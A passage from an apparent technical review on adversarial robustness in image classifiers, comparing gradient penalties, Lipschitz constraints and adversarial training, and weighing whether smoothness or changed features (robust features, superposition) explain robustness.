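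This conflicts with the rough calculation from the quadratic bound, in which lower curvature increased the margin more than lower slope did. That calculation used averages and assumed that the curvature at the image stays the same over the whole distance. The intervention is better evidence because it measures robustness directly.

Curvature matters once the slope is small. Srinivas and colleagues show that, for a roughly quadratic loss with gradient *g* and normalized curvature *C*, a perturbation of length *r* changes the loss by at most about *r*‖*g*‖(1 + *rC*). The slope scales the whole bound, and curvature contributes more as *r* grows. Consistent with this, adding the low-curvature design to the gradient penalty raised accuracy by 0.8 points at a radius of 0.05, 2.3 points at 0.1 and 4.6 points at 0.2.

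There is no equally clean test of slope alone, because the gradient penalty also cut normalized curvature from 270.9 to 89.5. Srinivas and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that it happens because the softmax part of the loss's Hessian depends on the slopes of the logits. The largest radius is also less than half of the usual 0.5, where the gaps between methods could be quite different.

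Local linearity regularization, which Chongli Qin and colleagues introduced in 2019, seems to fit the same pattern. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Yang and colleagues, the network trained with it had more than three times the local Lipschitz constant of the adversarially trained network and about half the robust accuracy. One would expect this of a network that is fairly linear near each input but whose output still changes quickly there. However, a single run may not show the method at its best.

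### Gradient penalties on ImageNet

Since slope seems to matter most, the obvious method is to penalize it directly. Researchers had tried this for years with poor results on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues got it to work on ImageNet by minimizing

$$0.8\,L(x) + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

Here ε is 4/255, and dividing it by σ = 0.225 converts it to the scale of the normalized pixels. To first order, adversarial training also minimizes the loss plus ε/σ times this norm, but it weights the two terms equally. The gradient penalty gives the norm term one and a half times that weight, which may partly make up for the upward curvature of the loss that the first-order formula leaves out.

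The penalized Swin-B saw only unmodified images, yet its accuracy under AutoAttack came close to that of adversarial training:

| Attack radius | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 77.78% | 77.20% |
| 1/255 | 72.04% | 72.46% |
| 2/255 | 66.20% | 67.38% |
| 4/255 | 51.58% | 56.12% |

Both networks started from the same kind of pre-trained standard model. Each training update took five passes through the network with the gradient penalty and eight with three-step adversarial training. Increasing the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and reducing the loss's weight to 0.6 raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

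The gap widened with the radius. Adversarial training used a radius of 4/255, so it might have done better at 1/255 and 2/255 if it had used those radii in training. Under 100-step PGD, the gap stayed below 10 points at radii up to 32/255, though neither network kept much accuracy at the largest radii.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gradient penalty reached 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 42.05% for adversarial training. The penalty's clean accuracy was almost eight points higher. The adversarial training baseline looks weak, because Abad Rocamora and colleagues reached 46.95% at the same radius with ten-step PGD training. The true gap in robust accuracy may therefore be closer to seven points than to two.

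A gradient penalty is mathematically very close to adversarial training. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, estimate the gradient norm from the loss at a second point, a small distance *h* away in the attack direction *d*. The training objective is then

$$L(x) + \varepsilon\,\frac{L(x+hd)-L(x)}{h}$$

With *h* = 0.001, this is a gradient penalty. With *h* = ε, the two copies of *L*(*x*) cancel and leave *L*(*x* + ε*d*), the loss on an FGSM example, so the formula becomes FGSM training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compute the gradient exactly and never perturb an image, but their penalty amounts to training against an extremely small attack and extrapolating its effect to the full radius. It therefore shows that a network can become robust without training on large perturbations, but the method is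 not entirely different from adversarial training.

### Why the activation function matters

The gradient penalty fails badly in networks that use ReLUs. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a pre-trained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GeLUs or SiLUs, smooth activation functions of similar shape. They fine-tuned each version for three epochs to recover its accuracy, then trained copies for 50 epochs with each method. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

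| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the gradient penalty but by only 1 point with adversarial training. The switch matters more with the penalty because the training objective then contains the input gradient, so gradient descent has to compute how that gradient changes when the weights change.

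A ReLU unit switches on when its input exceeds a threshold *b*. If an image gives the unit an input of 0, the unit's slope at that image is 0 when *b* is positive and 1 when *b* is negative. Moving the threshold slightly doesn't change the slope, so gradient descent on a slope penalty doesn't move the threshold. If the unit is on, gradient descent can reduce the penalty only by shrinking the weights, which also shrinks the logits and makes classification harder.

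A softplus with β = 100 has a slope of 1/(1 + *e*^(100*b*)) at the same image. That is 0.27 when the threshold is at 0.01, 0.05 at 0.03 and 0.007 at 0.05. The penalty now pushes the threshold away from the image, and a small slope at the image means the threshold is some distance away. With a ReLU, the slope at the image would be zero even if the threshold were at 0.0001.

This suggests two ways for a gradient penalty to fail in a ReLU network. Training could break down, or it could flatten the loss at each image but leave sharp bends nearby. The clean accuracy of 16.94% points to the first. The ReLU result is therefore mainly a failure of optimization, and it is weak evidence about whether a ReLU network with small gradients would be robust.

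Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that training crashed even in smooth networks unless they used an adaptive optimizer such as Adam and a low initial learning rate. Both problems may help explain the disappointing results of earlier gradient penalties, such as the 21.32% robust accuracy that Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

### At the image or throughout the ball

At unmodified images, the penalized Swin-B and the adversarially trained one have the same average gradient norm and almost the same curvature. Their robustness still differs by 4.5 points, so smoothness at the image does not by itself determine robustness.

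The networks differ along the path from the clean image to the attacked one, where the penalized network's gradient and curvature grow faster. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalized network has overfitted to clean examples. They made these measurements on validation images, so the network has become especially smooth at unperturbed images in general, not just at the ones it was trained on.

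In theory, too, smoothness matters throughout the ball, because a guaranteed input margin depends on the local Lipschitz constant. Finlay and colleagues point out that a Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm anywhere in a region, and warn that the largest gradient norm at the training points can grossly underestimate it. The gradient norm at an image therefore matters only to the extent that it predicts the norm nearby. In the Swin-B it seems to do this well over short distances, since the penalized network had 98% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy at 2/255 and 92% at 4/255.

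Moving the penalty to other points in the ball should then close the gap. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues fine-tuned the penalized network for ten epochs with the penalty at randomly perturbed images, which raised its accuracy under AutoAttack only from 51.66% to 52.04%. In a second run, they penalized the gradient at three-step PGD examples and reached 56.49%, slightly more than adversarial training. But that run started from the adversarially trained network and lasted one epoch, so nearly all of its robustness was there from the start. The two results therefore only weakly suggest that smoothness matters most along the directions an attacker would choose. Starting the second run from the penalized network would have been a much better test.

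Part of the gap may have a simpler cause. The adversarially trained network nearly always has a large loss gradient on images that it misclassifies, whereas a penalized network (here the version with a weight of 1.4) often has a small one. If the overall averages are about equal, the adversarially trained network's gradients are probably smaller on the images that it classifies correctly, which are the only ones that can count towards robust accuracy. Some of the penalty's effect may thus be to flatten the loss on misclassified images, where this can't improve robust accuracy. Comparing gradient norms on correctly classified images alone would show how much of the gap this explains.

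### Limits on the Lipschitz constant

Some methods limit a network's Lipschitz constant instead of its gradient at the training images. In principle, this limit applies throughout the ball around each image. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) keep the singular values of every weight matrix below a fixed maximum throughout training. This works best with the Muon optimizer, whose updates have a bounded size, so a small correction after each step is enough to enforce that maximum.

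Two small fully connected networks, one constrained and one standard, both had a clean accuracy of about 45% on CIFAR-10. The constrained network had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, compared with 7,618.8 for the standard one. On 2,000 test images, the constrained network's accuracy fell more slowly as the ℓ2 attack radius grew.

The networks' equal clean accuracy makes this a useful comparison, but the 500-fold difference in the bounds is misleading because each bound is a product of layer norms, which can be far above the true Lipschitz constant. Part of the difference may also come from the scale of the logits, since the constrained network gave the correct class a lower probability on unmodified images. The networks also used different optimizers, so the limit on the weights may not be the only reason for the greater robustness. An accuracy of 45% is very low for CIFAR-10. In the convolutional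 networks that Liang and Huang tested, strong limits on layer norms made robustness worse.

Global limits also reduce accuracy substantially in larger models. Newhouse and colleagues trained language models with 145 million parameters on internet text. A model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 reached a validation accuracy of 21.2%, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, they had to relax the limit on the weights until the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to guarantee anything in practice. The largest activation they observed in that model was only 160, so the model probably operates far from the worst case that the bound allows.

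Khan and colleagues enforce a local limit by sampling. Their network maps an image to an embedding. During training, they add Gaussian noise to each image and apply a penalty if the embedding moves by more than *L* times the distance between the original and noisy images. They freeze the embedding network and compare different classifiers on top of it. One stores a prototype image for each class and chooses the class whose prototype has the nearest embedding. If an image's embedding can move a distance *m* without changing the prediction, and the limit *L* holds, then the image's input margin is at least *m*/*L*. As with logits, shrinking all the embeddings doesn't improve this bound, because *m* and *L* shrink by the same factor.

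On MNIST, the prototype classifier with the Lipschitz penalty kept about 53% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.20, while every network without the penalty fell to almost zero. Its accuracy under FGSM was much higher, about 81%, so the loss still curves a great deal within that radius. On CIFAR-10, the penalty brought no gain on one of the main measures, the average ℓ2 perturbation that the Carlini–Wagner attack (a search for the smallest successful change) needed to fool the prototype classifier. The average was 0.194 both with and without the penalty. Khan and colleagues conclude that Lipschitz training alone is "clearly not sufficient".

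One reason is that, with *L* set to 0.032, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 violated the limit. Random sampling is also a poor way to find the directions to which an embedding is most sensitive. Suppose an embedding stretches one direction in CIFAR-10's input space by a factor of 1 and all the others by 0. A random neighbour would differ from the image mostly in those other directions, so the average stretch would be only about 0.014, well within the limit. An attacker who moves in the sensitive direction would get about 70 times that stretch. Adversarial training searches for such directions, which may be why it needs no explicit limit.

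### What else a smoothness penalty changes

Even if a penalty matched adversarial training exactly, smoothness might not be the cause, because the penalty could work by changing the network's features. For example, suppose a linear classifier is trained on images in which one pixel is 1 in class A and −1 in class B, while another 100 pixels are 0.05 in class A and −0.05 in class B. An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 can reverse the signs of the 100 faint pixels but not the sign of the strong one.

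A weight of 2 on the strong pixel gives the classifier a logit gap of 2. The classifier's slope, measured in the ℓ1 norm, is then 2, and the attacker can lower the gap by only 0.2. A weight of 0.4 on each faint pixel also gives a gap of 2, but the slope is then 40, and the attacker can lower the gap by 4, enough to change the prediction. A slope penalty and adversarial training therefore both move weight from the faint pixels to the strong one. In this classifier, having a low slope relative to the gap is the same as relying on the robust feature, so it makes little sense to ask which of them causes the robustness.

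In a deep network, smoothness and the choice of features can vary separately, because the slope can differ from place to place. But smoothness alone can't protect a network that relies only on the faint pixels, because an attacker could give an image of class A exactly the faint pixels of an image of class B. No function of those pixels, however smooth, could classify both images correctly under attack. So if a standard network depends on features that an attacker can reverse, any penalty that makes it robust must reduce that dependence. Robust features alone aren't enough either, because a network could use only the strong pixel but put its threshold at 0.95, and a change of 0.1 would still cause an error.

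These penalties do seem to change what networks respond to. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adversarial examples for SVHN networks trained with CURE looked like the digits the networks mistook them for. Other researchers had found the same effect in adversarially trained models. The input gradients of the penalized Swin-B look like faint versions of the image and follow its edges, much like those of the adversarially trained network, while a standard network's gradients look like noise.

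Both accounts explain equally well why the low-curvature networks stayed vulnerable. On the smoothness account, the networks were still steep, while on the feature account, they still relied on non-robust features, because a curvature penalty does little to remove features that a network uses in a nearly linear way. Telling the accounts apart requires changing the features without penalizing either slope or curvature.

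## Whether changed features account for the smoothness and the robustness

Standard training can produce a partly robust network if the training images contain mainly robust features, although nothing in the training penalizes slope or curvature. This is the most direct evidence that changing the features can itself improve robustness. But such a network is much less robust than an adversarially trained one, and nobody seems to have measured how smooth it is. Smoothness also affects features, because limiting a network's slope changes which parts of an image it responds to. In simple models, the change in features and the change in slope are the same change in the weights.

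### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function *f* from an image to a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if *y*·*f*(*x*) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker perturbs every image in the most damaging way allowed:

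$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature is a useful feature that fails this test. The definition depends on the norm and the radius, so the same feature can be robust to one kind of attack and not to another.

A variant of an example that Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues published in 2019 shows how these features affect a linear classifier. Each input has 101 numbers. One is a strong feature, either 1 or −1, that matches the label *y* 95% of the time. The other 100 are weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.3*y* and variance 1. One classifier uses only the strong feature, and another uses the average of the weak ones.

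| Classifier | Slope (ℓ1 norm of weights) | Typical score | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, ℓ∞ radius 0.6 | Accuracy, ℓ2 radius 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 1 | 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Average of weak features | 1 | 0.3 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.2% |

The average of the weak features has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign is wrong only when it falls more than three standard deviations below its mean. An attacker who moves every feature by 0.6 can shift that mean to −0.3, which makes almost every prediction based on the average wrong. The same attack can only reduce the strong feature from 1 to 0.4, which leaves its sign unchanged.

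Both classifiers have the same slope and no curvature, so neither a Lipschitz constant nor a Hessian would show that one of them is fragile. They differ in the ratio of score to slope, which bounds the input margin. Under an ℓ2 attack, the average becomes the more robust classifier. Its ℓ2 slope is only 0.1, so its typical ℓ2 margin is 3, compared with 1 for the strong feature.

Training would not keep the two slopes equal, because cross-entropy also sets the scale of the logits. With unlimited data, standard training would learn the true log-odds of the label, which give the strong feature a weight of 2.94 and each weak feature a weight of 0.6. The slope is then 62.9, and the ℓ∞ attack reduces accuracy from 99.9% to about 0.2%. Adversarial training at that radius would give the weak features no weight and the strong feature a weight of about 3.3. The slope would be 19 times smaller, entirely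 because the classifier no longer uses the weak features. The sixteenfold difference in local Lipschitz constant that Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 could in principle have the same cause, although the two numbers are similar only by coincidence.

### Standard training on robustified images

Because nobody can list the features of a photograph, Ilyas and colleagues used a robust model to filter them. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and treated the activations of its second-to-last layer as its features. To robustify a photograph of a dog, for example, they started with a random training image, such as one of a truck. They changed its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until the robust model's activations matched those for the dog, and labelled the result "dog". Ideally, any feature that the robust model does not use keeps its value from the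 truck, and because the starting image was random, that feature no longer predicts the label.

They then trained a new network on these images in the standard way and tested it on ordinary photographs. As a control, they made a second dataset the same way but with a standard model as the filter. The last three columns show accuracy without an attack and under PGD at two ℓ2 radii.

| Training | Clean | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 |
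|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, filtered through a standard model | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, robustified images made from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The filtering procedure alone doesn't explain the robustness, because the control network has almost none. The images also don't merely encode the robust model's weights, since new networks with other architectures gave the same results. Raising the number of PGD steps to 2,500 and trying another attack loss lowered the accuracy by no more than two percentage points.

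But training on the robustified images carried over only part of the robustness. When those images were built starting from other photographs, the new network had 58% of the adversarially trained model's robust accuracy at a radius of 0.25 and 31% at 0.5. Ilyas and colleagues attribute some of the loss to ordinary overfitting and some to the mismatch between robustified images and ordinary photographs. The filter is also imperfect because an attacker could still fool the source model on many images. And standard training on robustified images does not stop a network from using a robust feature in a fragile way, with a badly placed threshold.

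A second experiment tested whether non-robust features are useful by themselves. Ilyas and colleagues added to each image a perturbation of ℓ2 length at most 0.5 that made a standard network predict some other class, then gave the image that class's label. In one version, they chose the new class at random. In the other, it depended on the original class, so that every dog might become a "frog". To a person, all the labels in the second version look wrong, and a network that learned the visible content would misclassify ordinary photographs. Yet networks trained on these images classified 63.3% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly in the random version and 43.7% in the other, compared with 10% for guessing. (Some visible information leaks into the random version, but in the second version it would lower the accuracy.)

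This result is hard to explain if adversarial perturbations exploit only irregular bumps in one network's loss, because a new network could not learn about real photographs from bumps peculiar to another network. But some adversarial examples may exploit only such bumps. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that don't transfer between networks, and found that a network trained on them doesn't learn to classify well. So non-robust features are one source of vulnerability, but not necessarily the only one.

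### Re-tests under other learners and stronger attacks

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question both halves of this account. They trained networks on robustified and on non-robust CIFAR-10 images, using supervised learning and three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's learned features. In the worst of the four cases, the robustified images gave 79% of the accuracy achieved with the original images, while the non-robust images gave only 31%. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between supervised and self-supervised networks, even with the same architecture. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one way of learning.

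That is a good reason to doubt that non-robust features describe anything important about the objects in the photographs. But supervised classifiers may still use them, and almost all measurements of smoothness come from supervised classifiers.

Li and colleagues re-tested robustness by building new robustified datasets and attacking the resulting supervised networks with AutoAttack. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, a network trained on images from an ℓ2-robust source kept 18.93% accuracy, close to the 21.85% of Ilyas and colleagues. At an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, accuracy was 12.37% in one test and 3.52% in another. The ℓ∞ test is harder, because an attacker who changes every value by 4/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image an ℓ2 distance of 0.87, but these accuracies are still far below what adversarial training achieves. The self-supervised networks were not reliably better, and one kept only 0.23%.

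Nikolaos Tsilivis and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks trained on the original robustified dataset were not robust to AutoAttack in the ℓ∞ norm. According to Li and colleagues, those networks were trained without data augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes to the training images), which can make a large difference. The size of the effect thus depends on how the network is trained as well as on the images.

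No one appears to have published a Lipschitz constant, gradient norm or curvature for any of these networks. Measuring these quantities would be useful because the training doesn't penalize any of them. If the network trained on robustified images has a lower slope relative to its logit gap than the control network, changing the features is enough to make a network smoother. The test would be easy to run because the robustified CIFAR-10 images are public and gradient norms take little compute to measure.

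### Input gradients that follow the edges

Features also affect the input gradient, which looks like an image in robust models and like noise in standard ones. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured this difference for Swin Transformers on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. For each pixel, they took the gradient of the correct class's logit and kept the largest absolute value among the three colour channels. They compared this with the strength of the image's edges, computed as the sum of the squared horizontal and vertical changes in brightness. The table gives the average correlation between the logarithms of the two, and the same figure for the gradient of the loss.

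| Training | Logit gradient and edges | Loss gradient and edges |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Gradient penalty | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| Adversarial | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| Edge regularization | +0.61 | +0.39 |

The standard network is most sensitive in flat regions of the image, such as a clear sky, while the robust ones are most sensitive at edges. For the first three networks, the correlations have standard deviations of only about 0.15 to 0.16, so the standard network's correlations hardly overlap with those of the other two.

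Gradient size can't explain this difference. Multiplying a gradient by ten adds the same constant to all its logarithms, which leaves the correlation unchanged. But the gradient penalty, which acts only on the gradient's size, produced the same correlation as adversarial training. So in a deep network, making the loss less steep also changes where in the image the network is sensitive.

Lipschitz limits seem to have the same effect. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) built networks whose Lipschitz constant cannot exceed a chosen value. They gave each layer's weight matrix singular values of 1 and replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts the activations in small groups. A ReLU that is off blocks part of the gradient, so a constrained ReLU network can reach the maximum slope everywhere only by becoming linear. GroupSort only reorders the activations,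 so the gradient keeps its length and the network can still be nonlinear.

On MNIST, the gradients of a network with constrained slope looked interpretable, while those of a standard network did not, although neither was trained on adversarial examples. Anil and colleagues show this only in pictures and do not measure alignment, and handwritten digits are much simpler than photographs. The result still agrees with the Swin figures, where training also limited slope and the features changed with it.

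They also trained networks with the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant limited to 1,000. Even this high a limit can protect an image, because they also trained for a logit gap of 100 or 300. The gap-over-Lipschitz bound gives an image with a gap of 300 an ℓ∞ margin of at least 0.15, which is more than the MNIST attack radius of 0.1 that Yang and colleagues list.

### Edge regularization

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used edge regularization to test whether forcing a network to have image-like gradients makes it robust. It would not if such gradients were merely a consequence of robustness. During training, they picked a class at random, favouring those to which the network assigned high probability, and rewarded a high cosine similarity between the gradient of that class's logit and a map of the image's edges. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so the regularizer does not directly limit how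 steep the logit is.

The network had a clean accuracy of 76.80% and kept 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 62% of the adversarially trained network's accuracy under that attack. An earlier method that aligned gradients with representative images of each class had helped on small datasets but helped little on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take the result as evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. But they give no gradient norm for this network, so it may also have become less steep. The method could also make the loss straighter. Two almost identical images have almost identical edges, so a gradient that follows the edges must point in almost the same direction at both images. GradAlign's penalty also encourages this alignment. Edge regularization therefore doesn't separate the effect of changed features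 from the effect of smoothness.

A network could also partly satisfy the penalty without changing any prediction, because the penalty pushes the gradients of several classes toward the same edge map. The network could add one edge-sensitive term to all the logits, and that term would cancel out of the loss gradient. This may be why the edge-regularized network has the highest correlation in the table for logit gradients but only +0.39 for loss gradients.

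Two variants of the penalty failed. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried to align the loss gradient, training made no progress even after 27 epochs. When they aligned the absolute value of the logit gradient, the resulting gradient had the right size at the edges, but its sign kept switching from pixel to pixel. The absolute values looked like the image, but the network was not robust. Robustness therefore requires the gradient's signs to form coherent patterns, in addition to the network being sensitive in the right places, because rapid alternation between neighbouring pixels is fine detail that a small perturbation can reverse.

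### Why a robust gradient looks like the image

For a linear classifier without a bias term, alignment and robustness are almost the same quantity, as Christian Etmann and colleagues pointed out in 2019. If the score is *w*·*x*, its gradient is *w*, and the ℓ2 distance from *x* to the decision boundary is

$$\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos(w,x)|$$

The length of the image is fixed, so the margin can grow only if the gradient aligns more closely with the image. For the two-pixel image (3, 4), a gradient along (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 with the image and gives a margin of 3. A gradient along (3, 4) has a cosine of 1 and gives a margin of 5, the largest possible. A ReLU network is also linear in a small region around each image, but its linear function there usually has a bias term, and the boundary may lie outside the region. Both weaken the connection between margin and alignment.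 The formula also concerns alignment with the pixel values rather than with edges.

Ilyas and colleagues prove a related result for two classes of normally distributed data with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The best classifier's gradient is proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, so when the coordinates are independent, it divides each coordinate's mean by its variance. Training against ℓ2 perturbations replaces Σ with

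$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

where λ becomes smaller as the attack radius grows. (The theorem covers a slightly relaxed version of the problem and radii up to some limit.) The identity matrix *I* adds roughly equal amounts to all the variances, which matters most for coordinates whose variance was tiny.

Suppose one coordinate has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.3 and variance 0.01, so the second is faint but very reliable. The standard gradient is proportional to (1, 30) and depends almost entirely on the second coordinate. With λ = 1, robust training raises the learned variances to 2.62 and 1.11, and the gradient becomes (0.38, 0.27). Its length falls from 30 to 0.47, and its cosine with the line between the two class means rises from 0.32 to 0.95. The same change in the learned covariance therefore makes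 the classifier more robust and 64 times less steep, and turns its gradient towards the difference between the classes.

Real images differ from this model because most combinations of pixel values look like noise and never occur as photographs. Researchers often picture realistic images as a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible inputs. In 2023, Suraj Srinivas, Sebastian Bordt and Himabindu Lakkaraju attributed image-like gradients to off-manifold robustness, meaning that the output changes less when an input leaves this surface than when it moves along it. The gradient of such a network must lie mostly along the surface, in the directions in which realistic images differ.

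Suppose the two pixels are equal in every realistic two-pixel image, so each image has the form (*a*, *a*). The scores 10*x*₁ − 6*x*₂ and 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ both equal 4*a* on such an image, so classifiers that use them agree on every realistic image. But the first score's gradient, (10, −6), has a length of 11.7, while the second's, (2, 2), has a length of 2.8, so the second classifier's ℓ2 margin is about four times as large. The second classifier is smoother and more robust, although both classifiers respond in the same way to the differences between realistic images.

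This differs from dropping a useful but fragile feature, because the excess part of the first gradient, (8, −8), never helped to classify any realistic image. Off-manifold robustness can therefore explain why a penalty on slope helps and makes gradients look better, even if the network loses no useful features. However, nobody knows the exact surface of realistic photographs, so researchers have to approximate it with generative models. The explanation is also incomplete, because the mislabelled images of Ilyas and colleagues show that at least some adversarial perturbations carry useful information about ordinary photographs.

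### Feature purification and superposition

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li proposed another explanation, feature purification, in 2020. On this view, standard training finds the right features but leaves each hidden unit with small, unwanted weights on many other patterns, and adversarial training removes those weights. They proved this for a two-layer ReLU network on artificial data, in which every input combines a few patterns from a large set.

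Suppose a hidden unit has a weight of 1 on its own pattern and 0.05 on each of 400 other patterns. An ordinary image contains perhaps five of the others, each with strength 1 and a random sign. Together they typically shift the unit's response by only 0.05 × √5, or about 0.11, so the small weights do little harm in normal use. But an attacker can add a little of all 400 patterns at once. At a strength of 0.1 each, they shift the response by 400 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2, twice as much as the unit's own pattern does at strength 1. Removing the small weights cuts the sum of the unit's slopes over all the patterns from 21 to 1, and the unit still detects its own pattern as well as before.

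Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to a similar kind of interference. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. This works while few features are active at a time, but each active feature slightly disturbs the others, and an attacker can make many small disturbances add up.

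Gorton and Lewis tested how superposition relates to adversarial vulnerability, using toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. The features' sparsity (how often each is zero) controls how much superposition a network learns, so they trained 30 networks at different levels of sparsity. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to perturbations 10% as long as the input, although vulnerability dipped where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis then trained networks on an equal mix of clean and adversarial examples. These networks had less superposition and were less vulnerable than non-robust networks at the same sparsity. In one comparison, the average interference between different features was about twice as high in the non-robust network as in the robust one.

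They did not measure smoothness, but the toy network's structure links it directly to superposition. If *W*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, the network's output for feature *j* is

$$x'_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i (W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_i + b_j\Big)$$

When this ReLU is on, the derivative of output *j* with respect to input *i* is *W*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ, which is the interference between the two features. Reducing the interference therefore makes the output less steep in the directions that an attacker uses. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, and Gorton and Lewis think the arrangement of the features may matter too.

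The evidence from real networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations of ImageNet ResNet-18s trained at ℓ2 radii of 0, 1, 3 and 5. A sparse autoencoder approximates each set of activations using a small number of learned features. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. They say they can think of no other explanation, but the robust networks' activations may simply vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild even if no two features overlapped.

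Another of their results fits the interference account well. In the last stage of a ResNet-18, a clean image activated 126 autoencoder features on average, an FGSM example 128, and a PGD example 351. A strong attack thus seems to activate many features at once, as the purification and superposition accounts both predict. But Gorton and Lewis can't change superposition directly in a real network, and they say they can't tell how much of the network's vulnerability it causes.

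These accounts say that adversarial training removes impurities, whereas Ilyas and colleagues say that it removes useful but fragile patterns. Removing useful patterns must lower clean accuracy wherever robust patterns can't replace them. Removing impurities needn't lower it in itself, but Gorton and Lewis still expect a drop, because a network with less superposition has room for fewer features.

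### Three readings of the evidence

On one reading, smoothness causes the robustness, and the change in features is a side effect. This predicts that any method that lowers a network's slope relative to its logit gap throughout the ball will make the network robust. The gap-over-Lipschitz bound guarantees this for the trained network, and the near-success of the gradient penalty on ImageNet shows that lowering the slope also works as a training method. In the two-pixel example, a network becomes smoother and more robust without any change in how it treats realistic images. It is harder to explain on this reading why standard networks are steep, and why training on different images with the same objective should make a network more robust.

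If changes in features cause both the smoothness and the robustness, then replacing the training images should be enough to produce both. Training on the robustified datasets did produce part of the robustness, but its effect on smoothness wasn't tested. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues made the loss bend sharply during FGSM training by adding a faint pattern to the images, so features can at least determine curvature. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also increased the margins most for fine patterns, which a general reduction in slope can't explain. The main difficulty for this explanation is that smoothing a network also changes its features. The gradient penalty and the Lipschitz limits act on slope alone, yet they produced gradients much like those of adversarially trained networks.

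A third reading avoids this difficulty by treating smoothness and features as two descriptions of one change. On this reading, no training method can greatly reduce slope relative to the logit gap without changing what the network responds to, or the reverse. This follows from algebra in the linear classifier, the normally distributed data and the toy model of superposition, but it can only be approximately true in deep networks. A deep network may respond only to robust features while its output still changes too abruptly near some images, and it can lose its sensitivity to unrealistic inputs without changing how it treats realistic ones.

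To help choose between the readings, researchers could train several networks on the same robustified images, with gradient penalties of different strengths. If the features account for the robustness, the penalty should add little, because the images already contain few non-robust features to suppress. If robustness still rises steadily as the slope falls relative to the logit gap, then smoothness adds robustness beyond what the training images provide. Researchers could also measure how closely each network's gradients follow the edges, to check whether the penalty had changed the features again.
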